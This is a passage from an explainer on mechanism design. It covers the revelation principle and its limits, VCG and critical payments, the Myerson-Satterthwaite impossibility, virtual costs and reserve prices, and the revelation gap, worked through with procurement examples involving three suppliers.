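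Myerson then looks for a better plan among those that treat the two sides alike. If the cost is 0 and the value is 100, the work goes ahead at a price of 50. If the cost is 0 and the value is 20, it goes ahead with probability *q* at a price of *y*. If the cost is 80 and the value is 100, it also goes ahead with probability *q*, but at a price of 100 − *y*.

A buyer who values the work at 20 will not pay more than that, so *y* can be at most 20. A supplier with a cost of 0 must not gain by claiming a cost of 80, which requires

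½*qy* + ½ × 50 ≥ ½*q*(100 − *y*)

This simplifies to *q* ≤ 25/(50 − *y*). The limit is loosest when *y* is 20, which makes *q* at most 5/6. The two cases that depend on *q* arise half the time, so a worthwhile deal fails at least one time in twelve.

Plans that favor one side cannot be fully efficient either. If one were, averaging it with its mirror image would give an even-handed plan that was also fully efficient and satisfied the constraints, and no such plan exists. Haggling, deadlines and bluffing cannot help, because any equilibrium they lead to has an equivalent truthful mechanism, which must satisfy the same inequalities. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves a general version of this result for two parties who receive no outside subsidy.

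### Truthful does not mean efficient or practical

A mechanism in which suppliers report their types is not necessarily truthful. Brown University classifies the pay-as-bid tender as a direct mechanism if the only bids it allows are possible types. Each supplier then submits a number that could be its cost, but has good reason not to submit its actual cost. Dasgupta and colleagues warned that it could therefore be misleading to call even direct mechanisms "preference revelation mechanisms".

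A truthful mechanism can also choose the wrong supplier. In the example adapted from Kaplan and Zamir, B won the job although A was cheaper. In the direct version of that tender, A and B honestly report costs of 60 and 75, and the buyer still hires B. The conversion removes the firms' reason to lie but keeps the original tender's inefficiency.

Honesty is also a dominant strategy in some mechanisms other than VCG. A buyer could put the suppliers in a fixed order, ask for their costs, and award the contract for 70 to the first one that reports a cost of 70 or less. No supplier can change the price, so none gains by lying. But if B came first and had a cost of 65, it would get the job even if A's cost were lower. Holmström's theorem, which singles out Groves payments, applies only to mechanisms that always choose efficiently.

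Finally, the principle does not imply that real buyers should ask for types. *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle* (badger, 2014), a pseudonymous explainer, gives three reasons they might not want to: types may be too complex to communicate easily, participants may value their privacy, and participants may not trust the operator to keep to the rules after seeing their reports. In an open auction, A can win without revealing that its cost is 60, whereas in the converted pay-as-bid tender the buyer learns this and must still pay A 80.

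The proof assumes that the buyer will pay as promised. Doval and Skreta (2022) note that the revelation principle no longer simplifies the analysis when a designer can commit only to short-term contracts. The proof also assumes that suppliers can report any type. It shows only that honesty is one equilibrium of the new mechanism, which may have others.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes direct mechanisms as a tool for analysis. A researcher finds the best one and then "translates back" to a more realistic mechanism. In an example from badger's explainer, two housemates, Jack and Jill, are deciding whether to spend $300 on painting a room. Each privately values the result at between $0 and $300, with every value equally likely. Under the best truthful mechanism in the Bayesian sense, they paint only if their values add up to more than $375. Each then pays $150, and the one with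 the higher value also gives the other a third of the difference between their values.

Few housemates would think of that rule, but a simpler procedure has an equilibrium with the same results. Each housemate writes down a bid, they paint if the bids total more than $300, and each gets back half of any excess. In that equilibrium, each bids $25 plus two-thirds of their value. If Jack values the painted room at $240 and Jill at $150, they bid $185 and $125. The bids exceed the cost by $10, so each gets back $5. Jack pays $180 and Jill pays $120, as they would under the direct mechanism.

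## When does the revelation principle fail?

The proof of the revelation principle shows that honesty is one equilibrium of the new mechanism, but the suppliers may end up in another. Suppose that in a second-price tender B bids 0 while A and C bid 100. B wins and receives 100 for work that costs it 75. A could win only by also bidding 0, and it would then receive nothing for work that costs it 60. C would lose even more by doing this, and B cannot raise its payment by changing its bid, so these bids are an equilibrium. Yet the work costs 15 more than if A did it, and a buyer that values it at 100 gains nothing. Even if the firms do not know each other's costs, it is an equilibrium for B always to bid 0 and the others always to bid 100, as long as no cost is above 100.

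Honesty is still a dominant strategy here, but when B bids 0, A earns zero whether it bids 60 or 100. If B bid between 60 and 100, A would miss out on a profit by bidding 100, so a buyer can reasonably hope that suppliers will avoid such bids unless they have agreed on them. This hope is less reasonable when honesty is only a Bayesian equilibrium, because lying may then be the best response to other suppliers' lies.

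### A principle of optimism

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, asked how a designer must treat these extra equilibria for the principle to hold. Suppose the designer gives each mechanism a single score between its worst and best equilibrium payoffs, and small changes in the payoffs change the score only slightly. Whitmeyer proved that truthful direct mechanisms score as well as all others in every environment only if the designer always assumes its favorite equilibrium will occur. If the designer is even slightly more cautious, a mechanism with extra messages is strictly better in some settings.

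The proof uses an example with two participants, each of whom has type 0 or type 1 with equal probability. They report their types, and the pair of reports is the outcome. Both participants get 0 if they both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies, so each wants to do what the other does. For illustration, suppose the designer gets 10 if both tell the truth, 2 if both lie and −2 if only one lies.

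Honesty and lying are both equilibria. In the remaining equilibria, each participant lies half the time, and the designer gets an average of ¼ × 10 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 2. The designer therefore gets either 10 or 2 on average, depending on which equilibrium the participants play.

Now the designer adds a third message, "pass". Whitmeyer chooses the participants' preferences so that each one's payoffs are as follows.

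| Own message | Other tells the truth | Other lies | Other passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lie | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Pass | −½ | 1 | −½ |

Passing is better than lying whatever the other participant does, so nobody lies. When nobody lies, telling the truth is better than passing. Telling the truth is now the only equilibrium, and the designer is sure of getting 10.

A direct mechanism cannot copy this, because it allows only as many reports as there are types. To get 10 for every combination of types, each type must send a different report, which leaves none to serve as "pass". The only direct mechanism that can yield 10 is therefore the original one, perhaps with its labels swapped, and it still has the equilibrium in which both lie. Whitmeyer also gives a version in which each participant's preferences depend only on its own type, so interdependent preferences are not the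 cause of the problem.

The conclusion changes when the buyer can use payments. Suppose suppliers have independent private costs and the buyer can set any payments it likes. Whitmeyer proved that for any mechanism and any equilibrium in which suppliers are willing to take part, there is a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is the only equilibrium and the buyer's payoff is arbitrarily close to the original.

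The method adds side bets to the payments. Suppose there are two suppliers, each equally likely to have a low or a high cost. The buyer pays the first supplier a bonus if the two reports match and charges it the same amount if they differ. The buyer makes the opposite bet with the second supplier. If the second supplier is honest, it reports a low cost half the time, so the first supplier's bet is worth zero on average whatever it reports. The bets therefore don't change the incentive to report honestly. But if the second supplier always reported a low cost, the first could win its bet every time by doing the same, and the second would then want to change its report.

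When the stakes are high enough, each report must occur about as often in equilibrium as it would if everyone were honest. With private, independent costs, a supplier needs to know only this frequency about its rivals' reports, so it faces much the same choice as it would against honest rivals. It then does best to be honest too, provided the buyer has first altered the mechanism slightly so that lying is strictly worse than telling the truth when rivals are honest. Because of this change, the buyer's payoff is close to the original but does not always equal it.

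Bets of this kind would rule out B's plan of always bidding 0, but they have drawbacks that VCG avoids. The buyer must know how likely each cost is to set fair odds. An honest supplier breaks even on the bets only on average, and it could lose a large sum in any one tender.

### Suppliers that cannot tell every lie

The proof also assumes that a supplier can report any type, but a firm with no track record may be unable to pass for an experienced one. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) studied whether the principle still holds when the reports an agent can make depend on its true type.

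Suppose suppliers come in three grades, low, middle and high, and each can pass only for its own grade or the next one up. All of them want the work, but the buyer wants to hire only from the top two grades. Green and Laffont used an example with the same structure, and Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021) describe it in similar terms in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*.

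| Reports that win work | Low-grade supplier | Middle-grade supplier | High-grade supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle or high | Reports middle and gets work | Reports its grade and gets work | Reports its grade and gets work |
| High only | Gets no work | Reports high and gets work | Reports its grade and gets work |

The second rule does exactly what the buyer wants, but only because middle-grade suppliers misreport. No truthful mechanism that relies on these reports can do the same, because it would have to give work to suppliers that report a middle grade, and low-grade suppliers can make that report too.

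The usual conversion fails because the buyer sends the original mechanism's messages on the suppliers' behalf. When a low-grade supplier reports "middle", the buyer sends "high", as a middle-grade supplier would have, even though the low-grade supplier could never have sent that message itself.

The principle holds in this setting if and only if the possible lies are transitive, a result Zhang and colleagues take from earlier work by Kephart and Conitzer. Transitivity means that if a low-grade supplier can pass for middle and a middle-grade supplier can pass for high, then a low-grade supplier can also pass for high. In that case the old rules could not have kept low-grade suppliers out either, so the buyer loses nothing by asking for the truth. Lies are transitive, for example, when firms can hide certificates but cannot forge them. A firm with three certificates can pass for one with two,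 a firm with two can pass for one with one, and the firm with three can also pass for one with one by hiding two certificates.

Lying may also be possible but expensive. Suppose a supplier must pay 10 to pass for one grade up and 50 to pass for two grades up, and winning is worth 30 to any supplier. If only reports of "high" can win, a middle-grade supplier will pay 10 to qualify, but a low-grade supplier will not pay 50. If reports of "middle" can also win, the low-grade supplier will pay 10 to qualify. Kephart and Conitzer (2021), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, work out when the principle still holds with such costs.

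The best mechanism is much harder to compute when the revelation principle fails. Zhang and colleagues proved that the problem is then NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case as the number of types grows. This is true even if there are only two outcomes and every type prefers the same one. Zhang and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for cases where the principle holds and all types have the same preferences.

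Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, restores the principle by letting the mechanism specify what evidence a supplier must show as well as who gets the work. In the example, the buyer first asks suppliers to state their grade without proof. A supplier that says "low" gets no work. One that says "middle" or "high" gets work if it then shows evidence of a high grade. A low-grade supplier gains nothing by saying "middle", because it cannot show this evidence. Middle-grade suppliers still show evidence of a grade they do not have, but they have told the buyer their true grade.

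Limits on lying can also help a designer. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that one buyer and one supplier cannot always reach a worthwhile deal without a subsidy. Singh and Wittman (2001) showed how partial checks on what the parties say may make efficient trade possible.

### A buyer that reopens the price

In the running example, A reports a cost of 60 and the buyer owes it 75 under VCG. The buyer now knows that A would accept much less, so it is tempted to reopen the price and offer 61. A will agree if it has no better use for its time. But if A expects this, it will not report 60. If the buyer always pushes the winner's price down to about its reported cost, the second-price tender effectively becomes a pay-as-bid tender, and suppliers will overstate their costs as they do in any pay-as-bid tender.

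Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, studied a designer who cannot fully commit to the outcome and deals with only one privately informed party. They found that the designer can still use a direct mechanism in which honesty is an optimal strategy. However, the informed party may sometimes choose a lie that is equally good for it, which leaves the designer unsure of the truth.

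To see why such doubt matters, suppose a buyer needs a job done this year and next, values it at 100 each time, and cannot commit now to next year's price. The only supplier's cost is 60 with probability 2/3 and 80 with probability 1/3, and it is the same in both years. A buyer that is sure the cost is 60 will offer 60 next year. A buyer that thinks the two costs are equally likely gains 20 on average whether it offers 80, which the supplier will certainly accept, or offers 60 and gains 40 half the time.

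Now suppose a supplier with a cost of 60 reports 80 half the time. Reports of 80 are equally likely to come from a low-cost supplier and a high-cost one, so the buyer is willing to offer 80 next year. If the low-cost supplier always told the truth, the buyer would always offer it 60. Occasional lying therefore allows outcomes that full honesty rules out, provided this year's terms leave the low-cost supplier willing to make either report.

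Doval and Skreta found a way to keep the supplier's reports honest that can still leave the buyer unsure of the cost. The supplier reports its cost to a device, such as a piece of software or an outside firm, that does not pass the report on. The device sets this year's terms and announces how likely each cost is. In the example, if the supplier reports 80, the device announces that the two costs are equally likely. If the supplier reports 60, the device announces the same thing half the time, and otherwise announces that the cost is certainly 60. Both announcements are accurate for a buyer that knows how the device works, and they leave the buyer with the same beliefs as the supplier's occasional lies did.

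Doval and Skreta proved that devices of this kind can reproduce every equilibrium outcome of every mechanism the buyer could have offered. As in the ordinary theory, the supplier must be willing to take part and to tell the truth. The one new constraint is that whatever the buyer does next year must be its best choice given what the device has announced. Designing the device therefore includes choosing how much the buyer will learn from it.

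Skreta had earlier found that posted prices are best for a seller who offers a durable good over two periods, assuming the seller sees every message the customer sends. Doval and Skreta show that rationing the good can be strictly better when the seller has this wider choice of mechanisms.

These repairs do not extend to a tender with A, B and C. Bester and Strausz showed that their result fails when there are several participants, even if only one has private information. Evans and Reiche (2008), in *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle*, found that payments between the parties restore the result in that case, but not when two or more participants have private information. Doval and Skreta's theorem covers only one informed party. It also assumes that the buyer follows the rules within each round, so it does not cover a buyer who cheats during the tender itself.

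### When the buyer does not know the distribution of costs

The buyer had to know the distribution of costs to convert the pay-as-bid tender into a truthful one. A buyer without that knowledge can still run the original tender and let the suppliers use what they know about each other. *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design (Prior-independent Auctions for Budgeted Agents)* (Feng and Hartline, 2018) proposed the revelation gap, a measure of what a designer who doesn't know the distribution loses by insisting on truthful mechanisms.

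The measure starts from the best mechanism that someone who knew the distribution could design. A mechanism's guarantee is the fraction of that benchmark it is sure to achieve, whatever the distribution turns out to be. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, defines the revelation gap as

1 − (best guarantee of any truthful mechanism) / (best guarantee of any mechanism)

Here a truthful mechanism is one that asks suppliers only for their types and in which honesty is an equilibrium under every distribution of types. A buyer that only wants to hire the cheapest supplier loses nothing by using a truthful mechanism, because VCG selects that supplier under every distribution. The loss can be large when the designer has a different goal or faces other constraints.

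It is largest for a single buyer and a single supplier who trade through a mediator that cannot subsidize them. The mediator can toss a coin to decide which of them makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. This achieves at least half the gains from trade of the best mechanism for the true distribution, because total gains are the sum of the two parties' profits, and each party makes the offer half the time and then does at least as well as under any other mechanism. The mediator doesn't need to know anything about costs or values, but the parties need to know the distribution to choose good offers.

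A truthful mechanism offers no guarantee in this setting. It must work even when the parties are certain of each other's figures, so honesty must be a dominant strategy and no party may ever lose. Suppose such a mechanism made every worthwhile deal at least half the time, and exactly half the time in its worst case, where the buyer's value was 100 and the supplier's cost was 60.

This buyer could claim a value just above 60. The deal would go ahead at least half the time, at an average price of no more than about 60, since an honest buyer with that value must not lose money. The buyer must therefore expect a profit of at least 20 from being honest. The supplier could claim a cost just below 100, so it too must expect at least 20. But a deal worth 40 that happens half the time creates only 20 to share. The same contradiction arises for any probability of a deal above zero.

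The gap is smaller in the case studied in *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples* (Feng, Hartline and Li, 2021), where a seller has one buyer and a single sample from the distribution of that buyer's possible values. A truthful mechanism uses the sample to set a price. The seller can instead ask the buyer to agree, before seeing the sample, to pay 0.824 times whatever it turns out to be. The buyer knows the distribution, so it agrees if its value is at least 0.824 times the distribution's average. The cutoff therefore adjusts to the distribution even though the seller does not know it. The table's figures for this case apply to a standard class of well-behaved distributions.

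In the remaining case in the table, several bidders have the same limited budget and the aim is to give an item to whoever values it most. Feng and Hartline show that an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins but everyone pays their bid, matches the benchmark for every distribution that meets a regularity condition, while no truthful mechanism does. Hartline brings the results together.

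| Setting | Best truthful guarantee | Best guarantee of any mechanism | Revelation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer and one supplier, no subsidy | 0 | At least 0.5 | 100% |
| Pricing from one sample | 0.644 to 0.648 | 0.772 to 0.931 | 16% to 31% |
| Bidders with equal budgets | 0.37 to 0.99 | 1 | 1% to 63% |

One objection is that the designer could ask participants about the distribution and check their answers against each other. In theory this can come arbitrarily close to the benchmark, but Feng and Hartline consider such mechanisms fragile and impractical, and would rather limit the search to formats that people use. Whitmeyer shows that letting participants report the distribution along with their types restores the revelation principle, provided the designer is still optimistic about equilibria.

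Whitmeyer proves that when participants report only their types, and at least two of them have more than one possible type, the revelation principle holds in every environment only if the designer knows the distribution exactly. Even in a simple setting, a direct mechanism can miss useful knowledge. Suppose an adviser shares the designer's interests and knows the distribution, but has no private type. The designer could let the adviser decide, but a direct mechanism gives the adviser nothing to report.

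A designer might also learn the distribution of types by running the mechanism many times. Feng and Liu (2026), in *Stable Mechanisms*, point out that a mechanism and its truthful version then differ in what they reveal to the designer, even if they always lead to the same outcomes. Honest reports eventually reveal the whole distribution, while a posted price reveals only how many people accept it. Feng and Liu therefore represent each mechanism as a truthful one whose reports pass through a filter, which adds noise to hide whatever the original mechanism would have hidden. They call the result a "fictitious revelation principle".

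They use it to ask which mechanisms will last. A mechanism is stable if it is optimal under some distribution that fits the data it produces. Suppose a buyer values a service at 100 and offers a fixed price of 40. If 40% of suppliers have costs just below 40 and the rest have costs just below 70, the buyer gains an average of 24 per offer. It would gain 30 every time by offering 70. But the buyer sees only that 60% of suppliers refuse, which would also happen if those suppliers' costs were all above 100. In that case 40 would be the best price, so the mechanism is stable. Small price changes would not help the buyer either, because with a slightly higher price it would pay the same suppliers more, and with a lower one it would lose them.

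Feng and Liu prove in general that a seller's posted price is stable under small leaks of accurate information if and only if no slightly different price would bring in more revenue. A price far from the best one can therefore be stable. But if revenue rises to a single peak and then falls as the price increases, only the best price is stable.

### Suppliers that do not maximize expected utility

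The usual proof also assumes that participants judge a gamble by its expected utility. Many people do not. Cumulative prospect theory, a leading alternative that Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992, allows people to give too much weight to small probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains. Phade and Anantharam (2021), in *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents*, give an example with two participants who fit this theory in which the Bayesian version of the revelation principle fails. They also cite a 1989 result by Karni and Safra that the principle holds in general for second-price sealed-bid auctions only if bidders maximize expected utility.

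Under VCG, honesty is still a dominant strategy for a supplier that knows exactly what the job will cost, however it weighs probabilities. The difficulty arises when the supplier must compare gambles, for example because the job could turn out cheap or expensive. Under expected utility, the value of a mixture of two gambles is the weighted average of their separate values. Cumulative prospect theory does not have this property, so a supplier may care whether it learns the result of a random draw before or after it reports.

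Phade and Anantharam solve this by having the operator send each participant a private, random message before anyone reports. The outcome can depend on both the messages and the reports. This extra stage restores a form of the principle in which each participant does best to report its true type, whatever message it has received.

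## Is there a cheaper truthful mechanism than VCG?

If a buyer finds VCG's payment of 75 to A too high, the revelation principle lets it limit its search to truthful mechanisms. If it insists on always hiring the cheapest supplier, it usually won't find a cheaper mechanism. It can pay less on average if it is willing to reject some offers worth accepting.

### Why A's price has to be 75

Suppose B and C have reported 75 and 90, A's cost could be anything from 0 to 100, and the buyer wants honesty to be a dominant strategy. A's report can then affect whether A wins, but not the price. If the buyer paid 72 for a report of 50 and 70 for a report of 60, A would report 50 when its cost was 60. The buyer therefore needs a single price *p* for A if it wins and a single payment *t* if it loses.

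Efficiency requires that A win when its cost is just below 75 and lose when it is just above. Let *p* be A's payment if it wins and *t* its payment if it loses. For A to report a cost of 74.99 truthfully, winning must be at least as good for it as losing, so *p* − 74.99 ≥ *t*. At a cost of 75.01, losing must be at least as good as winning, so *t* ≥ *p* − 75.01. The same argument applies to costs even closer to 75, so *p* − *t* must be exactly 75. If losers receive nothing, the winner's price is 75, which is A's critical payment. The buyer could lower the price only by charging A for losing, which would violate the participation constraint.

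The result extends well beyond single contracts. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that only Groves payments make honesty a dominant strategy and the choice always efficient. Their proof assumed that participants could have any preferences, or at least any continuous ones. Holmström showed that a much smaller set of possible preferences is enough if it is "smoothly connected", meaning that any preferences in the set can change gradually into any others without leaving it. A range of costs without gaps meets this condition.

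A cheaper mechanism can be possible when there are gaps between the costs a bidder might have. Suppose everyone knows that A's cost is either 60 or 80, depending on whether it can reuse equipment from an earlier job. If B's cost is 75 and A reports 60, the VCG formula still pays A 75, but 60 would be enough. A would have no reason to claim a cost of 80, because it would earn zero profit whether it won at 60 or lost. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) shows that a seller facing such gaps can earn more than under the standard efficient mechanism, and derives the best efficient mechanism for these cases.

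The buyer can also save if it knows that A's cost is at most 70. A would then win against 75 whatever its exact cost, so the buyer could pay it 70 instead of 75. Ausubel and Milgrom exclude this case by assuming that any participant might have nothing to gain from winning.

### Would a weaker kind of honesty cost less?

A buyer might hope to save by settling for honesty as a Bayesian equilibrium. As before, write *q*(*c*) for the chance that an honest supplier with cost *c* wins, and now write *U*(*c*) for its expected profit. If it reported a higher cost *r*, it would win with probability *q*(*r*), and each time it won it would earn *r* − *c* more than an honest supplier with cost *r*. Honesty therefore requires

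*U*(*c*) ≥ *U*(*r*) + (*r* − *c*) × *q*(*r*)

The supplier with cost *r* must not gain by reporting *c* either, so *U*(*c*) can exceed *U*(*r*) by at most (*r* − *c*) × *q*(*c*). When *r* is very close to *c*, the two limits almost meet. Expected profit therefore rises at the rate *q*(*c*) as cost falls. If *k* is the highest possible cost, adding up these small increases gives

*U*(*c*) = *U*(*k*) + ∫ *q*(*s*) d*s*, with the integral running from *c* to *k*

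A supplier's expected profit depends only on its chance of winning at each cost and on the profit it would make at the highest cost. If two mechanisms match on both, the buyer pays the same on average under each, even if their payment rules differ. This is the revenue equivalence theorem, and Myerson points out that it implies Vickrey's earlier finding about first-price and second-price bidding.

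An efficient mechanism must award the contract to the supplier with the lowest cost, so the buyer can save only by reducing *U*(*k*). The participation constraint prevents *U*(*k*) from falling below zero, and under VCG it is already zero if a supplier with the highest cost has no chance of a profit. In that case, no other efficient mechanism that satisfies the constraint is cheaper on average. Ausubel and Milgrom credit Krishna and Perry with the general result.

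This argument assumes that suppliers' costs are independent. If they are correlated, the buyer may be able to keep the whole surplus, as one of Myerson's examples shows. In a version of that example for a tender, the buyer values the contract at 100 and two suppliers each have a cost of 0 or 90. The costs are both 0, both 90, or different, each with probability 1/3.

The buyer hires a supplier with the lowest report and pays it only what it reported. Any supplier that reports 90 must also accept a bet that pays it 15 if the other supplier reports 90 too, but costs it 30 if the other reports 0. A supplier whose cost is 90 believes there is a 2/3 chance that the other's cost is also 90, so it expects to break even on the bet. A supplier whose cost is 0 believes the chance is only 1/3, so it would lose 15 on the bet on average. This loss cancels its expected gain from claiming 90, which comes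 from a 1/6 chance of winning the job and earning 90.

If costs were independent, the bet would be worth the same to both types and could not separate them. Even with correlated costs, the scheme works only if the buyer knows the probabilities, and an honest supplier may pay 30 and get no work. In another equilibrium, both suppliers always report 90, and the buyer pays a total of 120 for a job worth 100.

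### Refusing to buy from expensive suppliers

When suppliers' costs are independent, a buyer can pay less only by changing who gets the work. By the formula for *U*(*c*), the profit of a supplier whose cost is 60 rises with its chance of winning if its cost were 70, 80 or 90. If the buyer refuses to hire at those higher costs, it therefore also pays less to suppliers with lower costs.

A buyer offers a fixed price to one supplier, whose cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Raising the offer from 50 to 51 increases the chance of a deal by one percentage point. The buyer pays 51 for each extra deal, but also pays 1 more whenever the supplier would have accepted 50. Those cases are 50 times as likely as an extra deal, so they add 50 to its cost. Each extra deal therefore costs the buyer about 101, although the work costs the supplier only about 50.

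In general, let *F*(*c*) be the probability that a supplier's cost is at most *c*, and *f*(*c*) the probability density at *c*. The supplier's virtual cost is

*c* + *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*)

The second term is the extra profit that the buyer must leave to cheaper suppliers in order to hire at cost *c*. To derive it, average *U*(*c*) over all possible costs. The chance of winning at cost *s* adds to the profit of every type with a lower cost, and the supplier is one of those types with probability *F*(*s*). Its expected profit is therefore *U*(*k*) plus the integral of *F*(*s*)*q*(*s*). Adding the expected cost of the work, which is the integral of *s* × *q*(*s*)*f*(*s*), gives

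expected payment = *U*(*k*) + ∫ [*s* + *F*(*s*)/*f*(*s*)] *q*(*s*) *f*(*s*) d*s*

On average, then, the buyer pays the virtual cost of the supplier it hires. The buyer's best policy is to set *U*(*k*) to zero, rank suppliers by virtual cost, and buy from the lowest only if its own value exceeds that virtual cost. Myerson derived the equivalent rule for a seller.

The rule works without modification if virtual cost always rises with actual cost, because a supplier then can't improve its chances of winning by reporting a higher cost. If virtual cost falls over some range, Myerson's solution gives all costs in that range the same priority. The winner still receives its critical payment, calculated under the new ranking, so reporting true costs remains a dominant strategy.

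When costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a supplier with cost *c* has a virtual cost of 2*c*. A buyer who values the contract at 100 should therefore buy only if the lowest cost is below 50, which it can do by running a second-price tender with a price ceiling of 50.

With two suppliers, the lower cost averages 33.3 and the higher 66.7. Under VCG the buyer pays 66.7 on average and gains 33.3. Under the ceiling there are three possibilities:

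- Both costs are above 50 a quarter of the time, and the buyer buys nothing.
- One cost is below 50 half the time, and the buyer pays 50.
- Both are below 50 a quarter of the time, and the buyer pays the higher one, which averages 33.3.

The buyer's average gain is ½ × 50 + ¼ × 66.7 = 41.7. The total surplus falls from 66.7 to 58.3, and the suppliers' combined profit halves from 33.3 to 16.7. The table gives the averages for one, two and three suppliers.

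| Suppliers | Buyer's gain, VCG | Buyer's gain, ceiling of 50 | Total surplus, VCG | Total surplus, ceiling of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 41.7 | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| 3 | 50 | 53.1 | 75 | 70.3 |

The ceiling works only if suppliers believe the buyer will stick to it. When the costs are 60 and 75, the buyer must give up a deal worth 40. If suppliers expect a higher offer later, they have less reason to accept a low price now.

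When the buyer expects one supplier to have higher costs, Myerson's rule also favors that supplier. In the earlier pay-as-bid example, A's cost was equally likely to be anything from 40 to 80, and B's anything from 60 to 140. Their virtual costs are 2*c* − 40 and 2*c* − 60, so the buyer in effect subtracts 10 from B's cost before comparing the two. If the actual costs are 60 and 75, A still wins, but it would have won with any reported cost up to 65, so the buyer pays 65 instead of the 75 it would pay under VCG.

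Because of B's advantage, the higher-cost firm sometimes wins the job. If B's cost were 68, B would win and receive 70, while VCG would have hired A for 68. The buyer accepts a few such results because the rule pushes A's price down further in the other cases.

A buyer who misjudges the probabilities would set the wrong ceiling or favor the wrong firm. Myerson notes that firms would still participate and bid honestly, so the only harm is a poor choice of rule.

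### One more supplier

The table also shows that an extra supplier is worth more to the buyer than the ceiling. Two suppliers under plain VCG leave the buyer 33.3, compared with 25 from one supplier at the best possible price. Three under plain VCG leave it 50, compared with 41.7 from two with the ceiling. In *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, Bulow and Klemperer (1996) proved this more generally for a seller, who in their setting does better with an ordinary auction and one extra bidder than with the best possible mechanism without that bidder.

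Their proof carries over to tenders. A supplier's score is the buyer's value minus that supplier's virtual cost. The buyer's average gain is the average score of whoever it hires, counting zero when it buys nothing. With the ceiling, the buyer gets the best score or zero, whichever is higher. Suppose the buyer instead removes the ceiling and adds a supplier. If the best of the original scores is positive, the newcomer cannot lower it. If they are all negative, the buyer gets at least the newcomer's score, which averages zero when the highest possible cost equals the buyer's value. Either way, the buyer does at least as well on average as it did with the ceiling.

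The newcomer's cost must be certain not to exceed the buyer's value. A firm with only a small chance of being able to do the job is worth much less to the buyer. The result also assumes that the suppliers look alike before they bid and that virtual cost rises with cost.

Bulow and Klemperer concluded that a seller should usually put its effort into attracting bidders instead of calculating the best mechanism, and should refuse deals that shut rivals out. They cite the sale of Paramount in 1993. Paramount's deal with Viacom included a $100 million fee if another company bought Paramount, which argued that it had obtained a better price in return for discouraging other bidders. QVC, a rival bidder, challenged the deal and won in the Delaware courts.

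### When the buyer's value is private too

So far everyone has known what the job is worth to the buyer. Now suppose only the buyer knows, and an agency runs VCG with the buyer as a participant. The agency must also give the buyer a reason to report its value honestly.

In the running example, the buyer would have got the work by reporting any value above 60, so it pays 60. A receives 75 as before, so the agency is 15 short. The agency can't charge the buyer 75, because a buyer with a value of 70 would decline a job that A could do for 60. If A were the only supplier, the buyer would still pay 60 but A would receive 100, so the shortfall would be the entire surplus of 40.

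Vickrey's marketing agency had the same drawback, which Ausubel and Milgrom call the main point of his 1961 article. Groves payments need not add up to zero, and Holmström's theorem shows that there are usually no other payments to choose from, which makes the problem harder to avoid.

Requiring only Bayesian equilibrium doesn't remove the need for a subsidy when there is one buyer and one supplier. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem rules out efficient trade without a subsidy if the supplier's cost and the buyer's value are independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges, and neither party can be made to take part at an expected loss.

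Suppose the supplier's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Under VCG, the buyer pays the supplier's cost and the supplier receives the buyer's value, so each gains the full surplus from the deal. By revenue equivalence, any other efficient mechanism must leave them at least as much on average. Their combined gains must therefore average at least twice the surplus, and a subsidy must cover the excess. The surplus averages 16.7, counting zero when there is no deal, so the subsidy must average at least 16.7.

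Without a subsidy, the parties do best in this case by trading only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. Chatterjee and Samuelson had already studied a simple game with an equilibrium that achieves this. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. A supplier with cost *c* asks for ⅔*c* + 25, and a buyer with value *v* offers ⅔*v* + 8.3. With a cost of 60 and a value of 100, they name 65 and 75 and trade at 70. If the value is 80 instead, the buyer offers only 61.7 and they miss a deal worth 20. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but they are the ones with the smallest gains, so the parties still get 84% of the possible gains.

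A fixed price also needs no subsidy and is even simpler. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that a fixed price can limit the loss to at most half of the possible gains from trade when the median cost is below the median value.

The impossibility depends on its assumptions:

- **Overlapping ranges without gaps.** If the cost is either 10 or 40 and the value either 0 or 30, a fixed price of 20 produces every worthwhile deal.
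- **Participation.** Myerson and Satterthwaite credit d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet with efficient mechanisms that need no subsidy, but some participants may expect to lose by joining.
- **Quasilinear payoffs.** Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, found that efficient trade is possible if people want the good more as they get richer and their private information does not affect their payoffs too strongly.
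- **Only two traders.** *Efficient Bilateral Trade* also cites work showing that several buyers can make fully efficient trade possible for some unequal distributions, and that the loss disappears as the numbers on both sides grow.
- **Independent information.** Kosenok and Severinov (2002), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, showed that with correlated types and at least three participants, efficiency without a subsidy is almost always possible. The method uses bets like Myerson's, but the participants pay one another.

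Kosenok and Severinov cite a general test by Makowski and Mezzetti for independent types. Efficiency without a subsidy is possible exactly when the Groves mechanism's expected deficit is no larger than the total fees participants would be willing to pay to join. In a tender, competition reduces the deficit by bringing the winner's payment closer to the winner's cost.

### A buyer with no idea of the costs

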